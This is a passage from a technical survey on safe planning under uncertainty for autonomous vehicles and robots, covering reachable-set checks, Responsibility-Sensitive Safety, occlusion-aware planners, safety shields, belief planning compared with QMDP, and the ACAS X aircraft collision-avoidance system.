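The check also needs a fallback manoeuvre, a plan that brings the vehicle to a safe state, usually a stop. The next step of a plan passes only if the vehicle could still carry out a fallback afterwards without colliding with another road user in any state that user could reach. If the next plan fails the check, the vehicle carries out the fallback that passed in the previous cycle. A vehicle that starts with a safe fallback therefore always has one, provided the sets contain every state that can occur.

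### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A check can also use fixed rules in place of computed sets. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe distance behind another car:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

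Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 3$, $b_{\min} = 5$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared, the safe distance is 21.0 metres.

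*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the RSS model prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The proof holds only under the model's assumptions, which include a limit on how hard the front car can brake. If the front car instead hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the rear car needs a gap of 35.1 metres rather than 21.0.

Every worst-case check assumes some limit on what other road users do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as rules that would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. Reachable-set methods also usually assume that other drivers obey traffic rules. Suppose a hidden car could be 40 metres away, its assumed top speed is 20 metres per second, and the autonomous vehicle needs 1.8 seconds to cross its path. The crossing passes the check because the car needs at least 2 seconds to arrive. At 25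 metres per second, the car would arrive in 1.6 seconds, while the vehicle is still in its way. A designer can assume a higher top speed, but the vehicle then has to wait for longer gaps.

### The price at the blind junction

At the blind junction, a strict check keeps a list of possible states and removes one only if a reading is impossible in that state. When a car is there, the sensor still reads "clear" 15% of the time, so no number of "clear" readings can remove "occupied" from the list. After ten in a row, the probability of a car is below one in 100 million, but the check still rules out going. The vehicle therefore always takes the detour, which has a value of 0, compared with 3.62 for going after two "clear" readings and 4.47 for the best policy.

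In return, the vehicle never collides at the junction, even if the sensor is worse than the designer thought or a parked van hides the same car in every sensor reading.

The designer could instead set up the check to treat the sensor as perfect. One "clear" reading then rules out "occupied" and the vehicle goes. This leads to a collision 3% of the time, even though every crossing passed the check, because the check guarantees safety only if the sensor is never wrong.

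Real junctions are often easier than this one. A vehicle can slow down or creep forward for a better view, and a clear line of sight to an empty stretch of road is much stronger evidence than a single 85% reading.

### Remembering where hidden vehicles could be

A planner that remembers what it has seen can be less cautious without weakening its guarantee. Suppose a van blocks the view of a lane from 10 to 40 metres before a junction, and cars travel at up to 10 metres per second. Without memory, the planner must assume a car is 10 metres away and could arrive in one second. If the vehicle saw that whole stretch empty one second ago, any car there now must have entered from the far end, so it is at least 30 metres away and needs at least 3 seconds. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) calls this approach sequential reachability, which uses previous observations to refine the set of possible hidden obstacles.

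Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combine such tracking with a planner that takes future views into account. They had in mind junctions like those where driverless cars have hit road users hidden behind larger vehicles. Their planner repeats these steps every 0.2 seconds:

1. It updates the set of positions where hidden vehicles could be. It moves them by every distance they could have travelled, then removes positions that are now in view.
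2. It samples 128 possible speed profiles for the next part of the route.
3. It rejects any profile that would hit a visible vehicle, assuming that visible vehicles move as predicted and no hidden one appears. This is the "hope" condition.
4. It rejects any profile that does not end with a safe fallback. The fallback is to brake as hard as possible after a delay of one planning cycle, and it must avoid every position that a visible or hidden vehicle could reach. This is the "prepare" condition.
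5. It sorts the remaining profiles into 32 groups by speed, keeps the best in each group, and extends these in the same way. Five levels cover five seconds.
6. It follows the best complete plan, which balances smoothness against keeping to the target speed. If no plan is left, it carries out the fallback from the previous cycle.

The first level has an extra test. The vehicle will drive that part of the plan before it can react to anything new, so the profile and its fallback together must be safe against anything others could do from now on.

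At each step in the tree, either nothing unexpected appears and the vehicle drives on, or something does and it brakes. The field of view moves forward with the imagined vehicle, and the planner removes hidden positions that the vehicle would by then have seen to be empty. This resembles Platt and colleagues' assumption that the most likely observation will arrive, but adds a braking plan in case it does not. The planner evaluates at most 128 + 4 × 32 × 128 = 16,512 profiles per cycle. Without the grouping by speed, there could be 128<sup>5</sup>, or about 34 billion.

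### Why the planner must anticipate the check

Nyberg and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated single-lane road with a crest. The car starts at 14 metres per second and has a target speed of 15. Visibility is 50 metres at first but only 15 near the crest. The car brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared, so at 15 metres per second it needs 25.5 metres to stop, including the delay of one cycle. With 15 metres of visible road, its maximum safe speed is about 11.3 metres per second.

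They compared three versions of the planner, each with an empty road and with a stationary vehicle hidden beyond the crest. The first ignored hidden vehicles, kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time when one was there. The second added a separate safety check to the same planner. The check changed nothing for about two seconds, then triggered emergency braking whether or not anything was ahead. The car stopped just in time when the hidden vehicle was there, but on the empty road it accelerated hard until the check intervened again.

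The full planner slowed down early, so the car could stop for the hidden vehicle without the check intervening. The other checked version also avoided the collision, but with needless emergency braking. Nyberg and colleagues call a planner like the full one "filter-aware" because it accounts for the check, or safety filter, when choosing a plan.

A planner that doesn't account for the check can do worse than no planner at all. Suppose the vehicle at the blind junction follows the policy that would be best without a check, but a strict check forbids going. The vehicle looks 2.7 times on average, and whenever it then tries to go, the check sends it on the detour. This policy is worth −2.7, while one that accounts for the check takes the detour at once and is worth 0.

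The crest test is small, with one lane and no traffic other than the hidden vehicle. Nyberg and colleagues give the 0.2-second cycle but no measured computing time, and they suggest replacing the check at later steps with a faster, learned approximation. They also assume perfect perception within the field of view. They propose relaxing this assumption by treating a margin at the edge of the view as hidden, which would help when the boundary is uncertain but not when perception misses an unlit cyclist in the middle of the view.

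### Contingency planning in 2025

Contingency planning prepares two or more courses of action that share a beginning, so the vehicle can delay its choice until it has more information. The planner by Zheng and colleagues computes an exploration trajectory, which makes faster progress, and a more cautious fallback. The two are identical for the first half-second of a four-second plan, so the next control command is the same whichever one the vehicle later follows.

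This planner is less strict than Nyberg and colleagues'. It uses reachable sets to calculate a risk score for hidden areas, and lowers the speed limit as the score rises. To calculate the score, it assumes that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, are equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden stretch, and travel at a constant speed that is equally likely to be anything up to 10 metres per second. In the simulations, the fallback reaches its lowest speed limit at a score of 40 and the exploration trajectory at 60. At a score of 20, the limit has therefore dropped by half of its range for the fallback and by a third for the exploration trajectory. The planner thus uses probabilities, as assumptions about where hidden cars are rather than as a belief that it updates by Bayes' rule.

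Zheng and colleagues simulated a busy junction where buildings and other vehicles block the view.

| Planner | Time to cross | Lowest speed | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and fallback | 12.5 s | 1.64 m/s | 24 ms |
| Control-Tree | 16.4 s | 0.003 m/s | 261 ms |
| ST-RHC | 17.9 s | 0 m/s | 43 ms |

Control-Tree, which prepares different continuations for different hidden situations, and ST-RHC, which optimises a single trajectory, both stopped or nearly stopped. A version of the new planner that ignored hidden vehicles collided. The full version took at most 45 milliseconds to plan, well within its 100-millisecond cycle. Its average planning time rose only from 23 to 29 milliseconds when the number of nearby obstacles increased from two to six.

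The planner also took a one-tenth-scale robot car through a model junction, with an average planning time of 27 milliseconds. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and the other vehicles, so the test did not cover errors in perception.

In *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead vary the assumed top speed of hidden obstacles. Their planner draws a circle around each place where an obstacle might emerge, with a radius equal to the obstacle's size plus the distance it could cover before the robot arrives. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a circle centred 3 metres away, an assumed top speed of 0.5 metres per second adds 1.5 metres to the radius, and 1 metre per second adds 3 metres. The planner computes several trajectories, each allowing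 for a different top speed, but all share their first segment. That segment must therefore be safe even for the fastest obstacle considered, while the later parts can be less cautious.

### Shields and limits on probability

A shield is a component that blocks actions which fail a safety check. A classical shield works on a system whose state is visible. It allows an action only if failure can still be avoided with certainty afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with one that meets this condition. The shield makes any policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

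Many systems can't avoid every risk, so designers want shields that keep the probability of failure below a limit, as a chance constraint does. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with only five states to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where no shield can have both properties.

Suppose traffic sends a vehicle down road A or road B with equal odds. Each road has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on crashes is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one of the roads crashes half the time, which is within the limit. A policy that takes the shortcut on whichever road it gets always crashes. When the vehicle is on A and proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what it would have done on B. If the shield allows the shortcut on both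 roads, it allows the policy that always crashes. If it blocks the shortcut on either road, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the road the agent did not take and blocks both shortcuts. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and allows both, so it never blocks an acceptable policy but can exceed the limit. A "saturated" shield allows a set of risks fixed in advance, for instance the shortcut on A only, to which no more can be added without breaking the limit.

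One method builds approximations to saturated shields from records of past runs. It allows another recorded action only if the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the failure limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, an agent that ignored safety failed 24% of the time. A classical shield cut this to zero but allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. The shield built from records allowed 66% and kept the failure rate at 20%. An older type of probabilistic shield, which judges each action separately, allowed every action and left the rate at 24%. The new shields can also learn while the system operates, but they must update only between runs, because an update during a run can break the guarantee.

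These shields require a visible state and a correct model. The difficulty remains when the state is hidden, because an MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state.

### Shields for imperfect perception

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) designed a shield for systems that recognise their surroundings with a neural network. They assume the designer knows how the system moves but must estimate the network's mistakes from a limited set of labelled examples. An interval POMDP replaces each observation probability with a range. For example, if the network never makes a particular mistake in 200 examples of a state, the 95% range for that mistake's probability still extends up to 1.8%.

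Each choice of probabilities within the ranges gives a different belief, so the shield has to track a set of beliefs. It starts from a classical shield that lists the safe actions for each state. It then allows an action only if every belief in the set assigns a total probability of at least $\beta$ to the states where that action is listed as safe.

At the blind junction, suppose tests show only that the sensor is right between 80% and 90% of the time, and $\beta$ is 99%. After two "clear" readings, the probability that the junction is occupied is between 0.3% and 1.5%, so the shield blocks the vehicle from going. A planner that assumed exactly 85% accuracy would calculate 0.77% and go. After three "clear" readings, the highest possible probability is 0.4%, so the shield allows the vehicle to go. If the true accuracy is 85%, a vehicle that goes after three "clear" readings and gives up at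 the first "occupied" earns 2.55 on average, with a 0.07% chance of a collision. It loses about 1.1 of the 3.62 it would earn by going after two readings, whereas the strict check loses all 3.62.

Tracking a set of possible states takes less computation than tracking a belief, but tracking a set of beliefs takes far more. The exact set of beliefs can gain many new corners after each Bayes update, and their number grows exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal keep only an upper and a lower bound on each state's probability and compute each bound with a linear programme. The resulting set contains every belief in the exact set, but may also include others.

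They tested the shields in 200 simulated runs per setting. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must follow a runway's centre line using a camera. In Obstacle, a robot moves on a grid with 50 states and only three possible observations. A run is "stuck" when the shield blocks every action. The table gives each shield's results at the setting with the fewest failures. The first of these shields, which Carr and colleagues published in 2023, tracks only which states are possible, like the strict check at the junction.

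| What the shield tracks | TaxiNet: failed, stuck, completed | Obstacle: failed, stuck, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 9%, 91%, 0% | 1%, 99%, 0% |
| One belief | 35.5%, 15.5%, 49% | 16%, 52.5%, 31.5% |
| A set of beliefs | 25.5%, 21.5%, 53% | 5.5%, 80.5%, 14% |

Without probabilities, the shield blocked nearly everything, as at the junction. Tracking a set of beliefs led to fewer failures than tracking a single belief, but a quarter of the TaxiNet runs still failed. The set of beliefs also no longer completes more runs than the single belief if the designer chooses the setting that completes the most runs. On TaxiNet, the single belief then completed 63% of runs and the set 53%. In CartPole, where a controller balances a pole and the observations nearly identify the state, every shield that could run kept failures to 1.5% or less and never got stuck.

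The formal guarantee is much weaker than a classical shield's. If the true observation probabilities lie within their ranges, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that an action on the safe list keeps the system safe for one step. Even with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for TaxiNet's 20 steps is only 36%, although 66% of test runs with that setting avoided failure. Raising the guarantee to 99% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.9995, which would block many more actions.

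On TaxiNet, which has 16 states, the shield took 83 milliseconds per decision when it tracked a set of beliefs and 9.4 microseconds when it tracked a single belief. Tracking the set was too slow to use on CartPole, with 82 states, or on a refuelling task with 344. Scarbro and Mangal also tried tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs. That version ran on all four problems, but it loses the guarantee because the sample can miss the worst belief.

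## When does belief planning improve results enough to justify its cost?

The fairest way to test belief planning is to compare it with a simpler planner on the same task, with the same sensors and computing time. Several experiments come close to this, and their results range from a nearly threefold rise in success to no clear gain.

### A robot arm picking up a cup

Kurniawati cites a 2018 robot demonstration in which planning with a very rough model of the uncertainty succeeded 100% of the time, while planning that ignored uncertainty succeeded 35% of the time. The figures come from *POMDP-Based Candy Server* (Hoerger, Song and colleagues, 2019). A six-jointed arm had to pick up a cup from a table, scoop sweets with it and put it back. The camera misjudged the cup's position by 3 centimetres on average, about the cup's radius, so a grasp at the estimated position could easily miss.

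The comparison covers only picking up the cup, with no obstacles and nobody moving it. The simpler planner, RRTConnect, computed a path to the cup's most likely position and tried to grasp it there. It succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, while the belief planner succeeded in all 20, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The belief planner sometimes nudged the cup before closing the gripper, which made the cup's position relative to the hand less uncertain. Lauri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an arm uses its first few pushes to find an object's centre of mass. But the belief planner could also retry after a failed grasp, and a run that recovered this way counted as a success. RRTConnect apparently made one attempt per run. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 73% of the time, and at least one of seven 95%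 of the time. A simple loop of looking, grasping and retrying might therefore have closed much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, because a bad grasp can knock the cup off the table and a badly calibrated camera may produce the same error at every look.

Hoerger and colleagues also gave the planner two macro-actions to help with retrying. One grasps and then scans the table again if the grasp fails, and the other scans and then approaches. In five runs without these macro-actions, with the cup moved once in each, the robot never picked it up. The planner never chose to scan because the benefit of a new scan lay beyond its planning horizon. With the macro-actions, the robot succeeded in 90% of runs even when someone moved the cup six times. It also completed the whole task in about 98% of some 150 runs during a seven-day public demonstration. These results are good evidence for belief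 planning combined with hand-written structure, but they don't separate the two contributions.

Planning caused little delay because the planner prepared each arm movement during the previous one, which took about 0.7 seconds. The arm paused for less than a tenth of a second between movements. Designing the models took more effort. Hoerger and colleagues wrote four separate POMDPs and added reward terms to guide the search, including a penalty of 700 for failing to reopen an empty gripper.

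### Drivers with hidden habits

Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, first measured how much a planner could gain from knowing other drivers' hidden traits. In their simulation, a car had to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. It could measure the position and speed of every nearby vehicle exactly, but each driver had eight hidden traits, such as preferred speed, preferred gap and politeness. A baseline planner treated every driver as average, and an omniscient planner knew all the traits. When the traits were independent and trips averaged half a hard-braking event, the omniscient planner reached the lane 9 seconds, or 50%, sooner than the baseline. A planner that has to infer the traits could not expect to save more time.

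POMCP with double progressive widening, a belief planner, closed about half of this gap when the drivers' eight traits were independent, and all of it when a single level of aggressiveness determined them. Another planner tracked the traits in the same way but treated the most likely values as certain. It hardly beat the baseline when the traits were independent, but it matched POMCP when they were fully correlated. Preferred speed was easy to infer because most cars drove near it, but it revealed the other traits only if they were correlated with it.

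POMCP ran 2,500 simulations per step while the other planners ran 500, so the extra search may explain part of its lead. POMCP also behaves much like QMDP when observations are continuous, so its gain on the freeway probably came from considering the whole belief when choosing the next action rather than from planning to gather information.

In a follow-up, *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) compared QMDP directly with a fuller planner. They built all their planners on the same kind of tree search and simulated 5,000 trips per setting. The car now had to reach the left lane within a kilometre. A trip counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or slowed below 15 metres per second.

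When driver traits were independent, QMDP clearly outperformed a planner that used only the average of the belief. POMCPOW, which keeps the uncertainty deeper in the search, clearly outperformed QMDP. When the traits were fully correlated, all three performed nearly as well as the omniscient planner. Compared with baselines that never learned about individual drivers, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe trips or raised the success rate by half.

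The car did not have to sacrifice reward to gather information in this task, so POMCPOW's lead over QMDP must have another cause. QMDP assumes that the car will know every driver's traits after one step, but independent traits stay uncertain for much of the trip. QMDP may therefore choose manoeuvres that depend on knowledge the car won't have in time.

The follow-up also tested the planner with inaccurate driver models. Performance fell considerably when real drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less, so a designer who is unsure should assume a wide range of drivers. Neither freeway study can show an effect on collisions, because both simulations remove any action that would lead to a crash.

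### A simple rule at a T-junction

In *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017) compared POMCP with a simple rule at a simulated T-junction without traffic lights. Under the rule, the car goes when approaching vehicles are more than 4.5 seconds away. They chose that threshold because it produced no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

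On right turns, neither POMCP nor the rule caused a collision, and POMCP was less than a tenth of a second faster. On left turns, POMCP was 0.4 seconds faster but collided in 2 of 1,000 runs, while the rule had no collisions. Two collisions are too few to show that the rule is safer, but POMCP had no safety advantage in these runs. It helped most in heavier traffic, where it saved up to 6 seconds per right turn but made other drivers brake for longer.

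Bouton and colleagues suspect that the planner's model caused the left-turn collisions. The model assumed that each car would keep a constant speed or acceleration, but the simulated drivers reacted to each other. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.15 metres after 2.5 seconds. The rule makes only a crude prediction for each car, but its designers had tuned it on the same simulator.

This junction had no occlusions, so the car had little reason to seek a better view. It has more reason when a larger vehicle hides part of a crosswalk. For that case, *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) uses a POMDP to determine how far the car should reduce its speed, given how uncertain the road ahead is. A car can also slow down for occlusions without using probabilities, as Nyberg and colleagues' planner did when it used only reachable sets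 to slow early for a road crest.

### Benchmarks where information has a price

Fuller planners outperform QMDP most when a system must give something up to learn, as in Light Dark and Sub Hunt. In Van der Pol Tag, another of Sunberg and Kochenderfer's tests, an agent chases a moving target, and its ordinary readings are too noisy to be useful. It can take a precise reading, but this carries a penalty of 5, compared with a reward of 100 for catching the target. POMCPOW scored 29.3, while POMCP with double widening, which tends towards QMDP, scored 16.4.

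In Laser Tag, by contrast, the range finder returns a reading at every step whatever the robot does. QMDP scored −10.5 and POMCPOW −10.3. DESPOT, which uses a different search, did somewhat better at −8.9, but that gain is small compared with those on Light Dark and Sub Hunt.

### How Vec-QMDP trades depth for speed

Jin and colleagues took the opposite approach with Vec-QMDP, a driving planner that does not plan for later observations so that it can search much faster. It divides 64 independent scenarios among eight processor cores, eight per core. Each core can apply one instruction to eight numbers at once, so it simulates its eight scenarios together. The planner uses the same method to check for collisions between the car and several other road users at once.

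A batch of simulations finishes only when its longest one does, so the planner gives priority to extending its eight search trees at similar depths. This made the search up to 24% faster in the scenes with the most uneven trees.

Once the search has chosen a sequence of actions, the planner refines the path. It draws new scenarios in which nearby road users behave dangerously more often than they really would, and corrects for this with importance weights. It generates one candidate path per scenario and scores each against the eight scenarios on the same core, which takes 512 comparisons instead of 4,096. The planner therefore chooses a path that does well on average over several scenarios, while the QMDP search requires this only of the first action.

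Jin and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a driving benchmark made from recorded traffic. Each scene lasts 15 seconds. In non-reactive mode the other road users replay their recorded movements, and in reactive mode they respond to the car. Val14 has 1,118 ordinary scenes and Test14-hard has 272 difficult ones. Vec-QMDP builds on the belief planner Hi-Drive. The HyP-DESPOT in this comparison is a version of Hi-Drive that runs on several CPU threads and, unlike the original HyP-DESPOT, doesn't use a graphics processor.

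| Planner | Planning time | Val14, non-reactive | Hard scenes, non-reactive | Hard scenes, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec-QMDP, best score | 14 ms | 94.36 | 82.84 | 84.23 |
| Vec-QMDP, shorter limit | 9 ms | 94.16 | 82.30 | 84.23 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 259 ms | 93.26 | 81.82 | 82.83 |
| Hi-Drive | 503 ms | 93.22 | 81.22 | 83.07 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 171 ms | 92.77 | 66.09 | 76.12 |
| Diffusion Planner | 80 ms | 89.67 | 75.30 | 68.77 |

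The belief planners' scores differ by less than two points in every column. PDM-Hybrid, which does not search a belief tree, trails Vec-QMDP by 1.6 points on Val14 and by almost 17 on the hard scenes in non-reactive mode. Considering many possible futures may therefore matter a great deal in difficult traffic, while how a planner treats later observations may matter much less. The evidence for this is indirect, because PDM-Hybrid differs from the belief planners in many other ways. A version of Diffusion Planner, a learned model, with an added refinement step came within about four points of Vec-QMDP on the same hard scenes.

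### Does QMDP preserve safety?

Jin and colleagues infer from their safety results that the QMDP approximation is no less safe than full POMDP planning. Those results cover only non-reactive mode and have no error margins. The last column below converts the differences into numbers of scenes, assuming each scene either passes or fails.

| Measure | HyP-DESPOT | Vec-QMDP | Vec-QMDP's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
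| Val14: no at-fault collision | 98.74 | 99.36 | About 7 fewer |
| Val14: safe time to collision | 90.79 | 93.91 | About 35 fewer |
| Hard scenes: no at-fault collision | 96.32 | 96.76 | About 1 fewer |
| Hard scenes: safe time to collision | 83.46 | 83.79 | About 1 fewer |
| Hard scenes: stays on the drivable area | 98.90 | 98.16 | About 2 more |

On Val14, the collision scores correspond to about 14 failures for HyP-DESPOT and 7 for Vec-QMDP. If the planners were equally safe and failed independently, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five. The difference in time to collision is much less likely to be due to chance. On the hard scenes, the differences are all too small to mean much. Turning off load balancing, which is only meant to affect speed, changed Vec-QMDP's collision score on those scenes by 0.22 points, half the gap between the two planners' scores.

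Even if Vec-QMDP is safer, its approximation may not be the reason. Vec-QMDP built 1,683 tree edges per millisecond and HyP-DESPOT built 10.9, which comes to roughly 24,000 and 2,800 edges over their full planning times. Searching more than eight times as many edges could make Vec-QMDP safer overall even if the approximation itself made it less safe. Separating the two effects would require giving both planners the same number of edges and changing only whether the search branches on later observations.

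HyP-DESPOT may also have behaved more like QMDP than its name suggests, because DESPOT too comes close to QMDP when simulated observations rarely repeat. In any case, the benchmark gives a planner little reason to gather information. It supplies the processed positions and speeds of surrounding road users, so the car gains almost nothing by slowing down to see past a parked van. In non-reactive mode, the car can't edge forward to find out whether another driver will yield, because the other vehicle only follows a recorded path. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one Jin and colleagues draw, which is that a fast QMDP planner can do about as well on safety as a slower planner that reasons more fully over beliefs, when information arrives without the car having to seek it.

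Jin and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP cannot fully plan to gather information, so they gave Vec-QMDP a bonus for reducing entropy and tested it on the rock-collecting task RockSample. On a 15 by 15 grid with 15 rocks, it scored 16.8, compared with 13.4 for DESPOT, and planned 157 times as fast.

However, Ye and colleagues reported 18.6 for DESPOT on a problem of the same size with one second per step. The settings may differ, but a well-tuned DESPOT might beat the repaired planner. RockSample also suits an entropy bonus unusually well. Sensing has no penalty other than the time it takes, and the only hidden facts are the values of the rocks, so the bonus can't lead the rover to gather irrelevant information.

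### The conditions under which it pays

The blind junction gives a simple limit on what information can be worth. Let $p$ be the probability that the junction is occupied, $G$ the reward for crossing and $C$ the penalty for a collision, with a detour worth 0. A vehicle that knew the state would expect $(1-p)G$. A vehicle that had to choose without looking would expect either $(1-p)G - pC$ or 0, whichever is larger. The difference between the informed and the uninformed vehicle is

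$$\min\{\,pC,\ (1-p)G\,\}$$

In the original example, with $p = 0.2$, $G = 10$ and $C = 100$, the limit is 8. If the penalty for looking exceeds the limit, the vehicle should not look, and a planner that never gathers information performs just as well.

The limit on the value of information is low when mistakes are reversible. Suppose the vehicle could back out of an occupied junction for a penalty of 2. With $C = 2$, information is worth at most 0.4, less than the penalty of 1 for a look, so the vehicle should go without looking and back out if the junction is occupied. In the cup task, a missed grasp is usually reversible but knocking the cup off the table is not, so careful planning matters most just before contact.

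A rare hazard justifies looking only if it is severe. If 0.1% of junctions are occupied and $C$ is still 100, information is worth at most 0.1. If $C$ is 10,000, the limit rises to almost 10. Looking once and going if the result is "clear" is then worth about 6, while going without looking and taking the detour are both worth about 0. But a planner that samples few scenarios would usually miss this hazard and go without looking, so belief planning helps here only if the planner also samples rare events more often than they occur.

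The limit applies to information from any source, so a high limit alone is not a reason to use a fuller planner. At the junction, QMDP does almost as well as the best policy if the sensor is always on, but it waits forever if looking is a separate action. The freeway is an intermediate case, where information arrives without a penalty but too slowly for QMDP's assumption to hold.

The gain also has to outweigh the delay. Vec-QMDP takes 65 milliseconds per plan, including 51 milliseconds to predict what other road users will do. With the same prediction time, HyP-DESPOT would take 310 milliseconds and Hi-Drive 554. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared and has 20 metres of clear road could safely drive at up to 17.4 metres per second with Vec-QMDP, 15.6 with HyP-DESPOT and 14.0 with Hi-Drive. The nuPlan scores probably don't account for this delay, since Hi-Drive scored well even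 though each plan took five times the usual 100-millisecond cycle.

The delay matters less at low speed. During HyP-DESPOT's extra 245 milliseconds, a car travels 3.7 metres at 15 metres per second, but only 1.2 metres at 5 metres per second. A car approaching a blocked view often has to slow down anyway, so the planner has time for a fuller search where looking is most valuable.

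## How have deployed systems handled the trade-off?

Aviation engineers had to decide how much belief planning to do before most carmakers did. An airliner's collision-avoidance system works from noisy measurements, must update its advice every second, and has well under a minute to get two aircraft safely past each other. For the newest version, ACAS X, the designers chose a method that amounts to QMDP, an approximation that plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step.

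Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It projects the paths of its own aircraft and a nearby one in straight lines, and tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off if the two aircraft will soon pass too close. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), engineers built this logic by hand over many years, and the justification for some of its rules has been lost. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) point out in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the latest version of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

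TCAS also assumes that pilots respond in a standard way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS told one to climb and the other to descend. The pilot told to climb instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other aircraft.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X replaces the rules with a table computed in advance. The designers model an encounter as an MDP with up to 10 million states, which record the positions and speeds of the aircraft. The actions are the possible advisories. A near collision carries a large penalty, and each advisory carries a small one, with extra penalties for reversing or strengthening it. The model includes probabilities for how the aircraft will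 move and how long the pilot will take to respond.

Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. It takes about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. An alpha-vector for 10 million states would take 80 megabytes at double precision, so four would take more space than the table.

In flight, the system represents its belief as weighted samples of the aircraft's states and updates this belief every second. Like QMDP, it averages the table's values for each advisory over the belief and picks the advisory with the lowest average cost.

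Suppose an aircraft is at nearly the same altitude as an intruder, and its sensors can't determine which is higher. The costs below are invented to show how the average works.

| Advisory | Cost if below the intruder | Cost if above | Average at 80% below | Average at 60% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Climb | 90 | 5 | 73 | 56 |
| Descend | 5 | 90 | 22 | 39 |

The system advises a descent when a descent is 80% likely to take the aircraft away from the intruder, but at 60% it gives no advice and reassesses a second later. A system that planned from the most likely state would advise a descent in both cases, and at 60% it would have a 40% chance of sending the aircraft towards the intruder. TCAS has this weakness because its trackers produce only a single estimate of each aircraft's state.

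### Why the approximation suits this task

ACAS X never has to choose between an advisory that avoids the intruder and one that helps locate it, because surveillance data keep arriving whatever the pilot does. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about the future, such as whether the intruder will level off, and an MDP handles this fully.

The optimised logic can also wait when waiting is useful. In a simplified version of the problem, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the best policy delays its advice when two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude, to see which one ends up higher. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay. The delay brings new information, unlike waiting at the blind junction, and the table also accounts for the growing danger as the aircraft approach each other.

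The same simplified model shows how much a computed policy depends on the model's assumptions. The designers first assumed that pilots always respond after exactly 5 seconds. The resulting policy gave no advice in the last 5 seconds before a collision, since it could no longer help. When they allowed for immediate responses, the policy kept giving advice closer to the collision. The full model therefore includes a wide range of delays.

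The intentions of pilots and controllers are harder to handle, because another second of surveillance may not reveal them. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, for example, two aircraft fly near each other on purpose. An early version of ACAS X gave 2,783 more advisories than TCAS in these encounters, an increase of more than a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute the increase to the model, which did not explicitly include parallel approaches. Their remedy was to treat such approaches separately, possibly with extra information from the other aircraft, rather than to search more deeply over beliefs.

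### Simulated safety and checks on the logic

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near midair collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 4.8%, compared with 9.0% for TCAS, and issued 40% fewer alerts.

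Holland and colleagues then spent fifteen months tuning the penalties through nine versions of the table. The early versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind that tell a pilot to climb or descend. The team raised the penalty for alerts in general and added one that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. They tested the result on millions of encounters generated from nine months of US radar records.

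| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions that the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Near collisions that the system itself caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
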